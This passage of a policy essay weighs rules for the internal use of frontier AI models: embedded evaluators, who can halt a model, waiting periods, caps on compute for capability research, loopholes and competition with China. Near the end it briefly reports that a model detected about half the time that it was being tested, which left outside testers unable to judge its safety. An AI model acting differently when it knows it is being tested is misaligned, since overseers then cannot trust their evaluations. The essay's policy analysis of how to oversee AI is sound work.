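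Companies could also satisfy the rules without revealing much. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy. This isn't proof of bad faith, since a legal filing and an internal policy have different purposes, but it means regulators may read one text while staff work from another. Embedded evaluators could compare the two, and Mowshowitz sees them as a possible partial answer to who should audit the reports and decide whether they are good enough.

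Regulators and evaluators may also have too few people. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, while six people can check only a slice of one AI company's work. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests in July covered 141,006 runs. Six people each reading 50 runs a day would need about 470 working days to read them all.

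Regulators and outside evaluators would have to let AI systems do most of the reading. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government build up its own ability to understand automated AI research now. They think this would be worth the cost even if the automation turned out to be harmless.

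Finally, outsiders can't verify a pause. One critic quoted by Hot Air accused Anthropic of missing its own training schedule and presenting the six-week delay as restraint. Nobody outside the company can check whether it had been ready to start in November. OpenAI's August restrictions raise a related problem, because much of the computing power it took from its Astra-class models went to other models. Verifying a pause would require seeing training schedules and records of computing power across the whole company, which an embedded evaluator might be able to do if its agreement allowed it. Rivals need the same assurance before they slow down too, and Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify agreements between them.

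### Who can stop a model

Better information does not by itself give anyone authority over a model. The table shows who would have information about internal use under each arrangement and who could act on it.

| Arrangement | Who sees into internal use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | State officials, through summaries and incident reports | The developer, though the state can seek penalties for violations |
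| EU AI Act | EU regulators, in detail only if a model counts as on the market | The developer, though the European Commission can order safeguards or withdraw a model from the market if the Act covers it |
| White House Accord | The company's chosen auditor and its board committee | The developer, including its board |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, then readers of their reports | The developer |
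| Amodei's proposed law | Regulators and licensed evaluators, before use begins | The developer and the government |

Evaluators can still influence a decision by publishing, because managers fear bad publicity and legislators may respond to it, but this takes time. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, as long as the release lag in the spare-time example, so a warning held for the final report might reach the public no sooner than the model. An evaluator who found something urgent would need the right to tell a regulator immediately, and the regulator would need the power to respond.

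The US government can already restrict a model without having a system to inspect it, as the Commerce Department's mid-2026 order to Anthropic showed. Officials who intervene with little information may stop a safe model or miss a dangerous one, and the developer has no clear finding to respond to.

Being able to block a model before internal use would not be enough either. A regulator with only that power would probably have approved Mythos Preview, since the model's most worrying behavior surfaced only after Anthropic's own review had cleared it. To correct that kind of mistake, the regulator would have to keep receiving information during internal use and be able to halt the model even after the company's research depended on it.

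## Waiting periods and compute limits on internal use

A regulator that can halt an unreleased model also needs rules on its internal use, because a developer can keep using a model for research while its release is delayed. For this reason ChinaTalk does not count longer release delays as "pacing", the usual term for deliberately running AI development below its top speed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that a rule slows development only if it reduces inputs such as computing power or the labor of people and AI models, or makes companies use them less efficiently. A waiting period on internal use reduces the help researchers get from the newest model, and a compute limit reduces the computing power they can use.

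### A wait before research

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model from the start, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

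For federal law, Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. He wants to draw a line somewhere between routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter data, and a loop with no human in it. He calls that loop "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it.

Under a waiting period, the models that researchers use keep improving, but with a lag. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and has to wait 90 days before using it internally. Its researchers would use January's model in April and April's model in July. If a regulator instead froze research at January's level, they would still be using January's model in July, and until they met some condition for moving on, such as better safeguards. Research would continue during the freeze at whatever speed January's model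 allowed.

Amodei's last principle is closer to a freeze. It would block companies from training or using models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

### How much delay a wait buys

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several rules. The forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* sets out a simple model of this kind, in which the rate of AI progress is the growth rate of effective computing power. A rule delays progress by slowing the growth of either computing power or software efficiency.

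The first three estimates in the table come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean.

| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for the first, 3.5 to 5 months for the second |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
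| 15% cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

A developer would probably train several models before it fully automated its research, yet the estimated total delay is only about as long as a single waiting period. This is because research continues during each wait, and staff lose only the extra help the newest model would have given them over the one they already have.

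Suppose that, without a rule, better models made research 1% faster each day. With a 14-day wait, researchers would work about 14% more slowly than they otherwise could, so they would lose about a seventh of a day every day. After 100 days they would be about 14 days behind. In the same 100 days, research without the rule would have become about 2.7 times as fast. In general:

Delay ≈ w × ln(s₁/s₀)

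Here w is the length of the wait, s₀ and s₁ are the speed-up from AI at the start and end of the period, and ln is the natural logarithm. The delay equals one wait if the speed of research rises 2.7 times, and two waits if it rises 7.4 times. For a 14-day rule, those delays are two weeks and four weeks, the same as Lifland's medians. The formula is an approximation that leaves out changes in computing power and overstates the delay when research speeds up a lot within a single wait. If AI's help stayed constant, the delay would be zero, because a two-week-old model would be as useful as the newest one.

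Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a more generous calculation, assuming that six more generations of Claude would pass before people lost control and that nothing would happen during each wait. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, three times Lifland's four weeks, but he still considered the offer hopelessly inadequate.

The wait may also overlap with delays that would have happened anyway. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when training ends, so if safety tests would have kept a model out of research for ten days, the rule adds only four.

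Anthropic moved its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Its other research continued, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the general problem that restricting computing power leads to unusually rapid progress later if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been.

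The delay may still have been worthwhile. It helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

A wait also gives people time to look for faults in the new model, and 14 days looks short for that. OpenAI needed roughly 55 days to recognize the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, so a 60-day wait would have been long enough. Even 90 days might not have been long enough to recognize Anthropic's earliest break-in. The comparison is loose because these incidents happened during training and tests, before any such wait would have begun.

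All of these estimates are uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks his model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he generously assumes that the rule would cover every incremental improvement to a model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and low estimates for his measures support its case. Even so, Lifland calls the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and useful as practice.

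### Limits on computing power

Larsen and Dean would rather cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable, and they give an example of how a company might divide its chips.

| Use of computing power | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
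| Other research, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The percentages are rounded. A company that trains its models on customers' conversations would have to count that use too, which raises the share for capability research to 66% without a limit and 20% with one.

A cap on internal compute causes more delay than a short waiting period because it applies every day and to all research, including experiments, training and the production of training data. It also covers the chips that run AI agents doing research, so a company could not avoid it by replacing experiments with more AI researchers.

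Parrack (2026) estimates in the Forethought report *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. By that relationship, cutting the share from 66% to 15% would reduce computing power by a factor of 4.4 and, as a rough estimate, halve the speed of research. In the earlier spare-time example, halving a threefold speed-up would give outsiders one month to spare instead of making them three months too late.

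A cap set as a fixed share of computing power gets weaker as a company buys more chips. If the company's total computing power tripled each year, 15% of the new total would exceed 66% of the original total after about 16 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. In its model, the horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon does too. On this view, a single cut in the share would set a company back once, and a lasting slowdown would require the cap to tighten as the total grew. The model rules out progress sustained by software alone, an assumption the paper describes as contestable.

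In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes combining several adjustable limits. A hard cap on research computing would guard against sudden dangers such as misalignment. Below that cap, a progressive tax would address gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to. A separate cap on single training runs would make evasion harder.

Capping the computing power used for research, rather than the total, also frees chips for customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would earn more from its existing models, and the public could adopt them faster while the next ones took longer to arrive. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would gain a year, and they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably not be enough to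 prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put more lasting rules in place.

### Loopholes and how to check for them

These rules depend on separating capability research from other work, and many projects count as both. As a safety measure, for example, OpenAI trained its models to remember instructions, but this also makes them better at other tasks.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) recommend counting toward the cap any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They don't have a precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capability from work it has labeled as something else. People and AI models would work together to classify the projects. The company would then publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capped category, picked at random in proportion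 to the computing power they use. A definition this broad would also limit some of the safety research that a slowdown should make time for.

A company could also avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a regulator counted a gain of 5 points on the Epoch index as significant, three updates of 4 points each would add 12 points, most of a year's usual progress, without any wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait. The second update would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait.

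Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with which model, so that compliance with the rules can be verified. For AI agents, the log would also record which research jobs they started, so an independent auditor could check whether a new model had done capability research during its waiting period. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and the auditor would verify it.

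Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method. They worry most about companies that use chips outside the logged systems or misclassify capability research, which can happen without anyone lying. They claim extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. They want companies to include the reports in their SB 53 safety frameworks at first and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry more liability.

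### Rivals who do not wait

A company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI wrote this concern into its safety framework in 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait on its own and proposes the longer one as a law for every company near the frontier.

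Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its rivals do. Scott Alexander disagrees with the campaign for companies to stop unilaterally. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks the main hope would lie with companies that take alignment seriously, and that stopping unilaterally would weaken them. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm have an obvious effect.

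A company that adopted a 14-day waiting period alone would lose little ground. If Lifland's estimates are right, Anthropic would lose roughly two to four weeks by the later stages of automation, out of a lead that is rarely more than a few months. A 15% compute cap would set a company back far more, so few would accept one without knowing that others had done the same. Larsen and Dean expect verified disclosures to help, because each company could see that its rivals were slowing down.

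### What a slowdown would cost against China

American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise overtake them. According to Rodriguez's *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

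ChinaTalk thinks the United States has more time to spare than this suggests. It adds about two months to the usual estimate of a seven-month lead over China, because American companies keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk also relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but China recovers about half of it through distillation.

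Because each step in ability requires several times more computing power, a company that gives up a large share of it loses less ground than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving shortens the lead by a little over three months. Going from a 66% share to 15% is slightly more than two halvings, or about seven months. On this estimate, a 15% cap would eliminate most of a nine-month lead, consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on inputs would remove part of the lead but probably not all of it.

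Parrack compares the pace of research instead. He estimates that the United States has 9 times as much computing power as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company spent half its computing power on research, the American one could match it with about 14% of its own. A 15% cap is therefore close to the strictest limit the United States could adopt alone without China doing research faster than it does.

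Parrack also doubts that going at full speed saves time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their model weights, and he argues that a lead is worth little if China could steal it overnight. He notes that the advantage could also fail in other ways, for example if China pooled its computing power or American export controls on chips broke down. If three equal Chinese companies pooled their chips, an advantage of 3.5 to 1 over each would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.

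In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead will seem large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, none had a clear answer. She argues that they treat China's ambitions as if it had already achieved them and its resources as if they were already capabilities, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

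China matters more the longer the slowdown has to last. Amodei appears to believe that careful choices and a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the government negotiates an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of China and partly because of AI's benefits. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

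### Whether to slow down yet

Some people think the evidence doesn't yet justify any slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan separate three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

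Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress toward automated research but consider it less clear how much this will speed up AI or how severe the risks will be. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, which could include later cures for diseases, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They recommend first deciding at what point automated research becomes dangerous. The government would act only if companies passed that point, by encouraging them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to the spread of existing AI.

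felipecalerof argues that pausing too early uses up time when safety work can achieve relatively little and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. He prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

A threshold is hard to enforce because somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. Current estimates of how much AI speeds up research inside developers range from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to trigger a rule reliably. Tests of the models also have problems. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

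A threshold would also come too late if companies began recording their computing power only after crossing it. Larsen and Dean argue that regulators could write a mandatory limit faster if companies had already built and tested a system for reporting their computing power.
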